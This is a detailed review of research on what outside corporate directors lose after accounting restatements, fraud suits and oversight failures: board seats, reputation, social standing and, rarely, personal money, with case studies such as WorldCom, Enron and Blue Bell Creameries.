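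Executive directors are more likely than outside directors to lose board seats after an accusation of fraud. Hoi and Robin (2010), in *Labor market consequences of accounting fraud*, tracked for three years the directors of US companies accused of accounting fraud. The accused company's executive directors were more than twice as likely as its non-executive directors to lose their seat there, and at least five times as likely to lose a seat on another board. Lower-ranking executives on the board fared about as badly as the top managers.

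If executives knew more about the fraud, it is reasonable that they lose board seats more often than outside directors. But this difference means that studies that combine all directors exaggerate the risk to outside directors. Hoi and Robin's study reports only relative odds, so it does not show how many non-executive directors lost a seat.

### Pushed out or leaving by choice

A director who leaves a troubled company may have lost the board's confidence or may have decided that the job was no longer worth the trouble, and companies rarely give the reason. In Srinivasan's sample, 144 of the companies that restated earnings downwards elected only some of their directors each year, and about a fifth of their outside directors left before their terms ended. An early exit can be a voluntary resignation or a dismissal presented as one.

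Pozner (2007), in *An Exploration of the Social Mechanisms Driving the Consequences of Earnings Restatements*, tried to distinguish forced departures from voluntary ones by examining who had the power to remove whom. Her sample was large, medium-sized and smaller US companies in the S&P 1500 index that restated earnings between 1997 and 2003. Executives on the board were more likely to leave when they could plausibly be blamed and when the chief executive was weak, which suggests they were forced out. Outside directors were more likely to leave when the board was more independent of management. Because outsiders dominate such boards, Pozner concludes that they left voluntarily to escape the stigma of the restatement. But an independent board may also be more willing to ask a member to leave.

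Srinivasan said in Chicago Booth's *The Ramifications of Restatements* that he planned to find out whether directors were forced off their other boards by studying the companies where they lost seats. Fich and Shivdasani found some evidence of both forced and voluntary departures. Directors lost more seats at well-governed companies, whose value rose when they left, which suggests that the companies wanted them gone. They also lost more seats at companies with a high risk of fraud suits, which suggests that the directors left to avoid another suit.

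Street and Hermanson (2019) reviewed this literature in *How do restatements affect outside directors and boards* and concluded that losing board seats is the main risk directors face after a restatement, well ahead of legal liability or SEC sanctions. Negative recommendations from advisers such as ISS and reduced shareholder support account for some of the loss. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consequences of Restatements for Outside Directors*, Street calls the evidence on why directors leave conflicted, partly because researchers have inferred their motives from public data without interviewing or surveying them. He also writes that nobody knows whether the consequences for directors improve a company's later accounts.

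Directors have a reason to prevent a restatement whether they expect to be dismissed after it or to want to leave. But a director who resigns loses less than one who is dismissed, because a director who resigns must value the seat less than the time and trouble of keeping it. Counting every lost seat at full value therefore exaggerates the penalty. Counts of lost seats also miss directors who leave before the trouble becomes public, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that some do. Street and Hermanson report that leaving early reduces the loss of seats on other boards.

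### A weaker effect in later data

Liu, Malik and Schoenfeld (2022), in *Falling through the Glass Ceiling*, used far more data than Srinivasan, covering 6,887 listed US companies from 2001 to 2018 and including 4,070 cases of a company restating its accounts in a given year. In ordinary years, 8.7 per cent of directors left. In the year after a restatement, men were no more likely to leave than usual, and women were 1.1 percentage points more likely. The study compared men and women on the same board in the same year, so the difference between them cannot come from anything that affected the whole board equally.

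Women were more likely than men to leave after a restatement, and the gap was larger when the restatement reduced earnings. Women who chaired the audit committee were 2.7 percentage points more likely to leave. Women who left received fewer new seats than men who left the same company, so resigning did not seem to protect their careers. Street's summary instead reports that female directors are less likely to lose seats after a restatement. Liu and colleagues found women 0.7 percentage points less likely to leave, but only in years without a restatement.

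Liu and colleagues found no penalty in the first year for men, who held more than 80 per cent of the seats. Three differences from Srinivasan's study may help explain this. Srinivasan followed directors for three years, although he found that most departures came in the first two. He studied only outside directors, while the later study included executives. His 264 companies had all corrected their earnings downward, while the later sample contained corrections of every kind.

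Restatements had also become much more common. Pozner cites counts of 58 in 1997, 330 in 2002 and 1,420 in 2006, when about a tenth of listed US companies restated. A restatement was a strong sign that a board had failed when few companies restated, but observers learn less about any particular board when hundreds restate in the same year, as the theory of herding predicts. The later restatements may also have been less serious on average, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

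### What the lost seats are worth

Srinivasan's figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty in money. Outside directors of companies that restated downwards were 15 percentage points more likely to leave that board than directors of the paired companies. The outside directors of each restating company also lost an average of 1.51 seats on other boards, against 0.75 at the paired company. Restating companies had an average of 4.8 outside directors, so each director lost about 0.16 more seats on other boards. Adding the 0.15 seats lost on the company's own board gives 0.31 seats per director. The table below values each seat at Yermack's estimate of $1 million and does the same for the later studies.

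| Event | Extra seats lost per director | Value at $1 million per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Downward restatement, own board (Srinivasan) | 0.15 | $150,000 |
| Downward restatement, other boards (Srinivasan) | 0.16 | $160,000 |
| Defendant in a fraud suit, own board (Brochet and Srinivasan) | 0.036 | $36,000 |
| Any restatement, own board, women, first year (Liu and colleagues) | 0.011 | $11,000 |
| Any restatement, own board, men, first year (Liu and colleagues) | About 0 | About $0 |

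The $310,000 estimate of the penalty for a downward restatement is probably too high. Yermack's estimate of a seat's value comes from Fortune 500 directors, and most of Srinivasan's companies were much smaller, with median assets of $224 million. At $300,000 per seat, the penalty would be about $93,000. Some directors who left a board would also have found another seat after Srinivasan's three-year follow-up, and some wanted to leave.

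The median director in Srinivasan's sample owned $255,000 of the company's shares and lost about $65,000 on them over the year of the restatement. If a board seat is worth $1 million, more than four-fifths of the director's total loss came from lost seats. If a seat is worth $300,000, the share is about three-fifths. By this estimate, a director without stock would keep most of the incentive to prevent a serious restatement. In the calculation for an ordinary $1 billion loss in company value, by contrast, stock made up about half of the director's loss. A restatement damages directors' reputations more because observers can blame the board for it, while a fall in value may be bad luck.

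These amounts are what a director loses after a failure is discovered. Beforehand, careful work is worth that loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of failure. If careful work lowers the chance of a serious restatement by 2 percentage points, it is worth about $6,200 to the director at the higher value per seat and $1,900 at the lower one. Both figures exceed the meeting fees of about $1,000 associated with better attendance in Adams and Ferreira's study. But a director can be sure of a meeting fee, and Srinivasan doubts that directors fully anticipate the loss of seats.

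### Failures outside the accounts

Almost all of this evidence is about financial reporting and share prices. The studies start from restatements, investor lawsuits, bankruptcies and option backdating. None starts from an industrial accident, an environmental disaster or a dangerous product.

The closest exception is Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), whose sample included frauds unrelated to securities. According to Brochet and Srinivasan, that study found no change in director turnover after the fraud. One study with a mixed sample is not conclusive, but it gives no reason to assume that the penalties for bad accounts extend to other failures.

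Penalties may also be smaller after failures that don't involve misstated accounts, such as accidents. A restatement identifies the quarters in which the accounts were wrong, so anyone can look up who was on the audit committee at the time. After a factory explosion, investigators may take years to establish when the board should have acted, and the board may have had no committee responsible for safety. Companies that share a director with the failed company also have less reason to worry after an accident, because it gives investors little reason to doubt their accounts. Srinivasan found that when a company announced a downward restatement, the shares of companies that shared a director with it fell by about 0.24 per cent, and by 1.41 per cent if the shared director was their own chief executive. Investors presumably feared that those companies' accounts were also unreliable.

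The studies also measure a failure's seriousness by its effect on investors. Srinivasan used the length of the misstatement and the amount of earnings involved, and Helland used the size of the settlement. Directors of a company that injured thousands of people without misstating its earnings would enter these samples only if investors sued over the fall in the share price.

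## Does the market for directors reward those who challenge management?

Directors who lose board seats after a failure do so once the damage is public, so the threat of that loss protects a company only if it changes what directors do beforehand. A director who suspects trouble can object, keep quiet, or resign before anyone else finds out, and each choice may increase or reduce the number of board seats they later hold.

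### Where busy directors put their effort

Many directors serve on several boards and cannot give each the same attention. Masulis and Mobbs (2013), in *Independent director incentives*, used this to test whether reputation motivates independent directors (outside directors with no other ties to the company or its managers). For independent directors at S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2006, they ranked each person's seats by the company's market value. A seat at a larger company brings more visibility and prestige, so directors who care about reputation should work hardest there.

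Directors with seats on several boards missed more than a quarter of the year's meetings in 3.08 per cent of cases at their smallest company and 2.13 per cent at their largest. Masulis and Mobbs found that, after allowing for the company's own size, a director was about a third less likely to miss this many meetings of a highly ranked board than of a low-ranked one.

To rule out the possibility that large companies simply run their boards better, Masulis and Mobbs looked at seats that rose in a director's ranking because another of the director's companies had shrunk. These directors then missed fewer meetings, compared with colleagues on the same board. In the strictest version of the test, which had only 81 such seats, the directors had been absent more often than their colleagues beforehand, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal.

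Dismissing a chief executive is better evidence than attendance that directors stand up to management. Masulis and Mobbs identified 380 forced departures. When a company's share performance fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, the chance that its board forced out the chief executive rose by 97 per cent if no director ranked the seat highly, and by 126 per cent if an average proportion of them did. Boards with more such directors dismissed fewer chief executives overall, perhaps because they chose better ones or were reluctant to offend them. Reluctance would not explain why these boards reacted more strongly to poor results.

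Some of the results are hard to take at face value. After a director's ranking of a company rose, its market value relative to book value increased by about 9 per cent compared with a similar company, which one director's better attendance could hardly have caused. These companies had been valued less highly than their matches, so a recovery in the share price may explain some of the increase. Masulis and Mobbs also stress that directors work harder on prestigious boards at the expense of their other boards, so smaller companies may lose what larger ones gain.

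### Refusing protection from takeovers

Executives often lose their jobs in a takeover, so they have a reason to want defences against one. Shareholders may prefer to keep the chance of selling at a high price. Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 1310 offered companies a set of legal defences, and boards could reject some or all of them.

Coles and Hoi (2003), in *New Evidence on the Market for Directors*, compared directors whose boards rejected every takeover defence with directors whose boards kept them all. Those who rejected them were three times as likely to gain seats on other boards and 30 per cent more likely to keep their own. The non-executive directors accounted for the gain in outside seats, and the executives for the higher retention. Other companies therefore rewarded the non-executive directors, as Fama's theory implies.

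The strongest alternative explanation is that the boards already differed. A company with confident managers and a good record might have rejected the defences with management's support, and other companies might have wanted its directors anyway. The directors also voted as a board, so the comparison doesn't show who argued for rejection or whether anyone had to confront the chief executive.

Later evidence on a different takeover defence, the poison pill, supports the same conclusion. A pill lets a company's other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder acquires too many, which makes a hostile takeover very expensive. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry (2024), in *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills*, compared directors within the same company and found that non-executive directors who adopted a pill received fewer shareholder votes, lost seats more often across all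 their boards and were less likely to win new ones. The penalties were larger when the pill was more costly to the company, and neither poor performance nor resistance to an actual bid explained them.

Johnson and colleagues also found that share prices rose on average when a director associated with a poison pill died unexpectedly, and fell when other directors did. Investors apparently thought the company would do better without the director who had adopted the pill. This makes it less likely that these directors lost seats through bad luck, although they may have annoyed investors in other ways too.

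### Voting against management in China

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish how independent directors vote, including who dissents and why. American companies do not publish directors' votes. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers all 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Such dissent occurred at only about 0.6 per cent of board meetings, and in 597 cases only one director dissented.

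Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals cannot explain their results. On the proposals that divided the independent directors, the average chance of dissent was 34.1 per cent. A director ten years older than an otherwise similar colleague was 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent, as Holmström's model predicts for people nearer retirement. The effect was concentrated among directors who already had a reputation, measured by press coverage or seats on other boards. Among those with press coverage, being ten years older reduced the chance of dissent by 22.5 points, from 45.6 per cent.

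Independent directors in China may serve at most two three-year terms at the same company. Directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were about 5 percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Industry experience did not explain the gap. This is good evidence that wanting to keep their seats makes directors less likely to dissent.

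Their caution was justified, as the figures for dissenters and their colleagues show:

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointed | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| New seats at other companies within three years | 0.15 more than colleagues | – |

Dissenting directors gained about as many board seats as they lost. They were 11 percentage points less likely to win reappointment and 3.6 points more likely to leave early, a combined loss of 0.11 to 0.15 of a seat, depending on how much the two overlap. They gained 0.15 of a seat elsewhere, worth roughly $1,000 a year in fees, since an average seat paid about $6,840. A director in a second term has no reappointment to lose and so gains overall.

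Only the less well-known directors gained seats by dissenting, which fits Holmström's prediction that a surprise matters most when observers know little about someone. They also bore most of the risk of losing their current seat. Directors with a strong reputation showed no clear gain or loss, yet they dissented more often than others, so they can't have been hoping mainly for new appointments. They may have wanted to protect the standing they already had, or felt secure enough to say what they thought.

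Fear of punishment could also explain much of the dissent. Under Chinese law, a director who opposed a harmful proposal can avoid penalties for it. At companies that regulators had sanctioned, 43.9 per cent of independent directors received some penalty, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent reduced that chance to 31 per cent. The odds of dissenting were nearly twice as high for lawyers, who should understand this protection best, as for directors from miscellaneous other professions. But regulators tended to treat all the independent directors on a board leniently if any of them had dissented, so a director who wanted only that protection could have let a colleague object.

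Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, found more support for the fear of punishment. Using data on 19,209 independent directors at 3,728 Chinese companies from 2004 to 2019, they compared directors' votes before and after regulators penalized a former board colleague. Directors voted against management more often after seeing a colleague punished for negligence, and the effect lasted. A colleague's penalty does not increase the number of seats on offer, so hope of new appointments is a poor explanation for this change.

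Researchers also disagree about whether vigilance helps directors' careers in China. Vigilant directors there tend to lose more directorships, according to *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, possibly because Chinese companies choose lax monitors who are easier to control. Even the gain that Jiang and colleagues found is small, and dissent may not have caused all of it. Comparing directors on the same board removes differences between companies, but directors bold enough to vote no may be people other companies would have approached anyway.

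Dissent seldom stopped a proposal, since 92 per cent of the ones directors opposed still passed. Its main effect was to warn outsiders. Share prices fell by 2.0 to 2.6 per cent around the announcement, banks lent the companies less over the following year, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation.

### What colleagues can do to a dissenter

A director who objects to management may keep every board seat and still be penalized in other ways. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) examined how directors who took part in changes that gave boards more control over management might face informal social sanctions, which the paper calls social distancing. They proposed that this was one way the corporate elite had resisted outside pressure for such changes.

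Many directors are also executives, and they meet one another on several boards. If a director helps to curb one chief executive, others may stop asking that director for advice or discussing decisions with them before meetings. The director then loses influence as well as social contact, because boards often settle matters informally before they vote. Directors who have seen this happen to a colleague may decide not to support the next reform.

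Social distancing is harder to measure than lost seats, because outsiders cannot count the conversations a director was left out of. Colleagues may also avoid a reformer for reasons unrelated to the reform, because someone willing to force changes on a chief executive may be difficult to work with on every subject.

The Chinese votes fit the idea that executives protect one another. Among independent directors, the chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely to dissent, and directors with a social tie to management, such as a shared former employer or home town, dissented less than those without one. Executives of other companies made up only 14 per cent of the independent directors in the Chinese sample, against about half in the United States. If executives are reluctant to oppose one another, American boards should produce less dissent than the Chinese votes suggest.

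But chief executives do not always support one another. Westphal and Zajac (1997), in *Defections from the Inner Circle*, used ten years of data on large US companies to show that some chief executives who sat on other companies' boards stopped deferring to management and began to favour independent control. These defections spread from company to company and contributed to stronger boards. The social pressure on directors to comply can therefore weaken, or even reverse, once enough of them change their minds.

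Directors of large US companies are also less connected through shared board seats than they used to be. Chu and Davis (2016) report that more than 90 people served on five or more major US corporate boards in 1974 and at least 75 in 1994. By 2012, only one person sat on five S&P 500 boards. When a director upsets a chief executive, word should therefore travel less far among other companies' directors, so evidence from before 2003 may overstate the social penalty for dissent today.

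### Leaving before the bad news

A director who foresees trouble and does not want a fight can resign. Companies usually correct their accounts long after the first error. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite an average of more than 700 days between the start of the first misstated quarter and the announcement of the correction. A director who leaves during that period was on the board while the accounts were wrong but is gone when reporters and shareholders start asking questions.

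Executives also appear to benefit from leaving early. In *Departure Status*, Pozner cites research by Semadeni and colleagues (2008), who found that executives who left before their organization failed suffered less in later employment than those who stayed, although some who left may have shared responsibility for the failure. She argues that observers can read a departure as a sign of poor oversight or as a principled decision to break with the company. She expects observers to take the kinder view of high-status directors.

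Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether outside directors leave before bad news, using data on 30,421 departures of outside directors from 10,513 listed US companies between 1989 and 2004. They used two methods to separate surprising departures from ordinary retirements. The first counted any departure before age 70 as a surprise. The second used a statistical model to estimate, from directors' characteristics, how likely each was to stay another year, and counted a departure as a surprise if the director had more than a 50% chance of staying.

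Over the 12 months after a surprise departure, companies' shares returned 0.23 percentage points a month less than those of companies that lost no directors. Expected departures had no such effect. Restatements and fraud suits rose by a large proportion after surprise departures but remained rare. In an average year 2.1 per cent of companies restated their accounts, and a surprise departure added about 0.4 points. For fraud suits the average was 2.6 per cent and the addition up to 0.9 points. More than 96 per cent of the companies that unexpectedly lost a director therefore faced no fraud suit in the period studied, so an outsider can learn little from a resignation alone.

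The most serious rival explanation is that losing a good monitor causes the company's later trouble. This may explain the falling share returns, but it is a poor explanation for the restatements and lawsuits, since the misconduct usually began while the director was still on the board. Another possibility is that the board dismissed a bad director. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined about 1,500 departures in which the director took a seat at another company in the same year, reasoning that other companies would not want someone dismissed for poor work. These directors tended to move from smaller, riskier and worse-performing companies to larger and more stable ones. The results on restatements and lawsuits still held in this sample.

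The timing of the departures is less certain, because company filings showed only that a director had left by the next annual statement. In 42 per cent of cases, the restatement came before the departure date that Fahlenbrach and colleagues had assigned. They say that excluding these cases made little difference. However, when they also excluded years in which an executive director left, the restatement result held under only one of their two definitions of a surprise departure.

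Board seats alone don't explain most of these exits. By Srinivasan's figures, a director loses about 0.31 of a seat on average after a serious restatement. A director who resigns early to avoid that loss gives up a whole seat for certain, which makes sense only if a replacement is available or the director has other reasons to go. Only 1,500 directors, about 7 per cent of the surprise departures, took a new seat in the same year. The others may have feared the extra work or damage to their main careers, and many must have left for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

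Whatever the motive for leaving, the company can lose the director best placed to help. Someone who has noticed a problem in the accounts knows which questions to ask, and a replacement needs time to learn them. The departure also removes a potential vote against management. If the director leaves without explaining why, the remaining directors and the shareholders may learn nothing from it.

Most directors leave quietly. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a study by Agrawal and Chen (2009) of 181 directors who resigned in a dispute between 1994 and 2006 and whose letters were made public. Share prices fell on the news, and the companies performed worse over the following year. Such a public resignation warns investors much as a Chinese director's dissenting vote does. But Bar-Hava and Segal (2010) examined the reasons given for 900 departures and found a higher risk of lawsuits after every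 kind, including those the director had not attributed to disagreement. They concluded that some directors conceal why they left.

Masulis and Mobbs found that directors were more likely to leave their lower-ranked boards when share performance was poor. The chance that they would leave one of these boards within a year rose from 10.5 to 13.1 per cent when performance fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter. The chance of leaving a higher-ranked board did not change significantly. Giving up a prestigious seat is itself a loss of standing, so directors have more reason to stay on those boards and repair the damage.

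### When objecting pays

A director gains a reputation for objecting only if outsiders learn of the objections. When a director objects in a private meeting, only executives and fellow directors hear it, and they are the people most likely to resent it. The director then damages those relationships without any reward from investors. American directors are usually in this position, except when the whole board makes a public decision, as it does on takeover defences, or when a director resigns and publicly explains why.

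Publicity helps a dissenting director only if the companies with vacancies want a strict director, as in Levit and Malenko's model. Whom the objection protects also matters. The directors who gained seats after rejecting takeover defences or voting against management at Chinese companies had mostly defended shareholders' money. None of these studies follows a director who objected to a profitable plan because it endangered people outside the company.

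A director whose career does not depend on the present seat is freer to object, as the Chinese votes suggest, and also freer to leave. A director with several offers can leave a small company in trouble, but has reason to stay and press for changes at a large one whose failure would be conspicuous. An unknown director with one seat and no offers has little reason to leave or to press for changes, especially where votes are secret.

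## How often do outside directors pay damages from their own money?

Outside directors almost never pay damages from their own money. Shareholders often claim more than a whole board owns. If directors really faced the risk of paying such claims, it would outweigh anything else that a director without stock stands to lose, including future income from a lost board seat.

### Thirteen cases in a quarter of a century

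Black and colleagues looked for every case from 1980 to the end of 2005 in which an outside director of a US public company had out-of-pocket liability. Public records were not enough, because most suits settle and the settlement papers often leave unclear, sometimes deliberately, who supplied the money. Besides searching court decisions, the press and SEC announcements, the researchers therefore interviewed people by telephone: senior partners at 24 law firms that sue companies and 67 that defend companies or represent insurers, and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Quite often one person remembered directors paying, and others then explained that an insurer or the company had paid. The search may have missed a few cases, especially early ones.

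The study found thirteen cases in which outside directors paid damages from their own money. That is 0.4 per cent of the 3,239 federal securities suits that investors filed against public companies between 1991 and 2004. The share of all suits is lower still, because the 3,239 leave out the 1980s and suits under state law.

The risk is higher for a director who is already a defendant, because most suits do not name outside directors. In preliminary data for 2000 to 2003, 19 per cent did. If that share held for all 3,239 suits, about 615 named outside directors, and the thirteen cases in which outside directors paid from their own money equal about 2 per cent of those. That figure is probably too high, since several of the thirteen were not federal securities suits.

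Trials posed even less risk to outside directors. Only 37 securities suits reached judgment over the period, and outside directors were defendants at the start of eight. Investors won damages against an outside director in one of them, and the investment bank he had founded paid for him. Black and colleagues also found 17 trials in which shareholders sought damages from outside directors for breach of fiduciary duty. The shareholders won six, and the directors paid some of their own money after one.

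In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had sold the company without informing themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which the company's insurance covered only $10 million. The family that controlled the buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

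Ten of the thirteen cases concerned failures of oversight:

| Company | What outside directors paid | Why others did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | $24.75 million | Bankrupt; insurers contested cover |
| Enron | $14.5 million, in two settlements | Bankrupt; claims far exceeded insurance |
| Trans Union | $1.35 million, to charity | Settlement exceeded insurance |
| Unnamed company, early 2000s | Several directors, a mid-six-figure sum each | Insolvent; low and contested insurance |
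| Independent Energy | Part of $2 million | Bankrupt; low and contested insurance |
| Unnamed company, sued by creditors | $300,000 to $400,000 | Bankrupt; low and contested insurance |
| Ramtek | $300,000 and legal costs | Insolvent; no insurance |
| Baldwin-United | Legal costs | Insolvent; no insurance |
| Unnamed company | Part of their legal costs | Insolvent; insurers contested cover |
| Peregrine Systems | Some legal costs | Bankrupt; insurers contested cover |

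Trans Union was the only solvent company among them. Two of the others had no directors' and officers' insurance. Ramtek, a computer graphics company, belonged to a generation of Silicon Valley companies that went without it in the hope of discouraging lawsuits, though lawyers could not tell who was insured until they sued. Baldwin-United sold this insurance to other companies but had none itself.

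The remaining three cases concerned personal gain. A Tyco director took a secret $20 million fee for helping to arrange an acquisition and had to return it. Directors of Lone Star Steakhouse lowered the exercise price of their own stock options, and one of them gave back his profit. At Fuqua Industries, directors approved a deal that benefited an executive, and the company's insurer later went bankrupt.

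### One claim and the layers it has to pass

A hypothetical case shows why so few outside directors pay damages from their own money. An explosion costs a Delaware chemical company $400 million in fines, compensation and lost business. The company has ten outside directors, each worth $5 million, and $100 million of directors' and officers' insurance. A shareholder brings a derivative suit for the whole $400 million, eight times the directors' combined wealth.

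The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder must either ask the board to sue its own members or persuade the court that asking would be futile. Shareholders almost always argue futility. They have to set out specific facts that cast doubt on the independence of most of the board, or on whether the directors exercised any real business judgment. The business judgment rule favors the directors by presuming that they acted honestly and on an informed basis.

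Exculpation clauses are a higher barrier. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law permits them, and virtually every public company incorporated in the state has one in its charter. If the shareholder can show only carelessness, such as skimming the safety reports, the court dismisses the case. The clause does not protect directors who acted in bad faith. In a 2005 ruling on the Walt Disney Company, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most such cases, defined bad faith to include "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". The shareholder therefore needs evidence that the directors knew of the danger and did nothing, and needs it before the court will order the company to open its files.

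Even if the shareholder has board minutes that show this, the company can appoint a committee of independent directors to decide whether the suit serves the company's interests. If they recommend dismissal, the court checks that the committee's members were independent and deliberated sensibly, and gives their conclusion only moderate scrutiny.

If the suit survives even that, it will almost certainly settle. Suppose both sides think the shareholder has a 25 per cent chance of winning at trial. A trial would cost the shareholder's side $5 million and the defence $15 million, and the defence costs come out of the insurance. A winning shareholder could then collect the remaining $85 million of insurance and at most $50 million from the directors. A 25 per cent chance of $135 million is worth $33.75 million, or $28.75 million after the shareholder's costs. The insurer would spend $15 million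 on the defence and run a 25 per cent risk of losing the other $85 million, an expected cost of $36.25 million. Any settlement between $28.75 million and $36.25 million leaves both the shareholder and the insurer better off than a trial, and the directors pay nothing.

Insurers have other reasons to settle. An insurer that unreasonably refuses a settlement within the policy's limit may have to pay the whole judgment, even if it exceeds the limit, and companies avoid insurers known for fighting their customers. The shareholder's lawyers have reason to settle too, because they usually earn a percentage of what they recover and nothing if they lose. They also don't want to prove deliberate fraud or illegal profit, because insurance policies exclude both. Conscious neglect of safety is not excluded, so a policy can cover behaviour that exculpation does not.

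In a derivative suit, the company pays the directors' legal costs but may not indemnify them for the settlement, since it would be paying itself. When investors sue directly for their own losses, a solvent company can usually pay the settlement as well, which further protects the directors' own money.

### When the layers give way

Now suppose the explosion bankrupts the company, which had only $20 million of insurance, and the creditors' representative brings the suit. The board can no longer block it, though exculpation still applies. A trial costs the same as before.

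| | Solvent company | Bankrupt, weak evidence | Bankrupt, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance that the directors lose at trial | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Insurance left after a trial | $85 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Directors' combined wealth | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Value of a trial to the side suing, after its costs | $28.75 million | $8.75 million | $28 million |
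| Directors' likely contribution to a settlement | Nothing | Nothing | About $8 million |

If the evidence is weak, the creditors do far better to accept the $20 million of insurance than to let legal fees use up most of it. If the evidence is strong, a trial is worth $8 million more to them than the insurance, so they can credibly demand that amount from the directors. The directors would agree to pay $800,000 each, because at trial they would have a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

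The directors' wealth affects the value of a trial as much as the evidence does. If one director owned more than $400 million and were liable for the whole award, a trial would be worth $95 million to the creditors even with weak evidence. It would be worth much less if the directors had only modest savings.

Black and colleagues call the combination that puts outside directors at serious risk a "perfect storm". It requires all of these:

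- The company is insolvent, and the likely damages exceed what it and its insurance can pay.
- The claim against the outside directors is unusually strong, which in practice mostly means a large claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933.
- The people at fault are also rich enough to be worth pursuing.

Section 11 covers false statements in the documents a company uses to sell new shares or bonds to the public. A director is liable for them unless he can prove that he took reasonable care. Investors suing over ordinary trading in existing shares must show that the director was at least extremely reckless, and outside directors rarely know enough about daily operations to be that reckless. In every securities settlement in which Black and colleagues found outside directors paying damages, and not just legal costs, the claim was under section 11.

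Outside directors can also lose money in what Black and colleagues call "can't afford to win" cases. If the company is bankrupt and has too little insurance or none, a director who did nothing wrong may have to pay lawyers for years to prove it, and settling may be cheaper. Ramtek's directors were in this position. Companies can now largely remove this risk by buying better insurance, including separate cover that managers' legal bills can't use up and that stays in force if an executive commits fraud.

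### WorldCom and Enron

The two largest payments came from settlements announced in 2005. One involved WorldCom, a telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002 after executives had concealed billions of dollars of costs. Investors recovered more than $6 billion, most of it from banks. The twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million, or about $2 million each, and insurers paid another $35 million. According to press reports, the directors' payments came to about a fifth of their combined wealth, excluding their main homes, retirement accounts and some property shared with spouses.

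Investigators concluded that the outside directors had not known about the fraud and that the auditor had assured them the accounts were sound. But one inquiry found the audit committee so inactive that it would probably have noticed only the most flagrant fraud. The board had also let the company give its chief executive more than $250 million in loans and guarantees on terms that no bank would have accepted.

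The section 11 claim was for $11 billion. Legal costs had already used up $15 million of the company's $100 million of insurance, and the insurers were trying to cancel the coverage, alleging that the company had lied in its application. In mock trials run by the investors' lawyer, juries assigned the directors an average of 20 per cent of the responsibility, or $2.2 billion of an $11 billion award. Even a very small share could have ruined them.

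Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after a more elaborate fraud. Ten outside directors paid investors $13 million, and insurers paid $187 million. The directors also paid $1.5 million to settle a US Department of Labor claim over employees' retirement plans. They had more warning than WorldCom's board, because the auditor had told the audit committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk and at the edge of acceptable practice.

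The Enron directors paid 10 per cent of what they had received from selling company shares while the fraud inflated the price, which implies sales of about $130 million. A director without stock would have had no such proceeds to return. The WorldCom settlement is more relevant to such a director, because the payments there depended on personal wealth.

In both cases the investors who led the suit insisted on personal payments. Alan Hevesi, who ran New York State's pension fund and led the WorldCom suit, said he wanted to send a message to directors everywhere. Many lawyers expected other funds to copy him. Black and colleagues doubted that such demands would often succeed, because an investor who leads a class action would breach its duty to the rest of the class by rejecting a good offer from the company and its insurers just to make directors pay. Directors who knew this could refuse to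 pay.

### Suits over ignored dangers

*Caremark* claims, named after the Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in *In re Caremark*, come closest to punishing directors for ignoring a safety risk. Under the rule that developed from that case, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its reports. Courts treat this as disloyalty, so exculpation does not apply. The claims are hard to prove, because showing that a reporting system worked badly is not enough.

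In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed customers. The board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for learning about food safety problems. Managers had received worrying inspection reports, but the board's minutes contained no sign that they had told the directors. Because the company sold only ice cream, the court thought this could amount to making no effort to oversee food safety.

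The decision gave boards a reason to put their company's greatest danger on the agenda and record that they had done so. It is less clear that the decision gives them a reason to act well on what they hear. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the rule to business risks that involve no breach of the law, so a danger that no regulation covers is a weak basis for a suit.

The Court of Chancery later let a similar claim proceed over two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that killed everyone on board. Shareholders argued that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The case settled, and insurers paid the whole amount.

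No such claim reached trial until 16 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Investors accused the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook, of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also alleged that the board had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. The suit originally sought at least $7 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), or $8 billion according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear.

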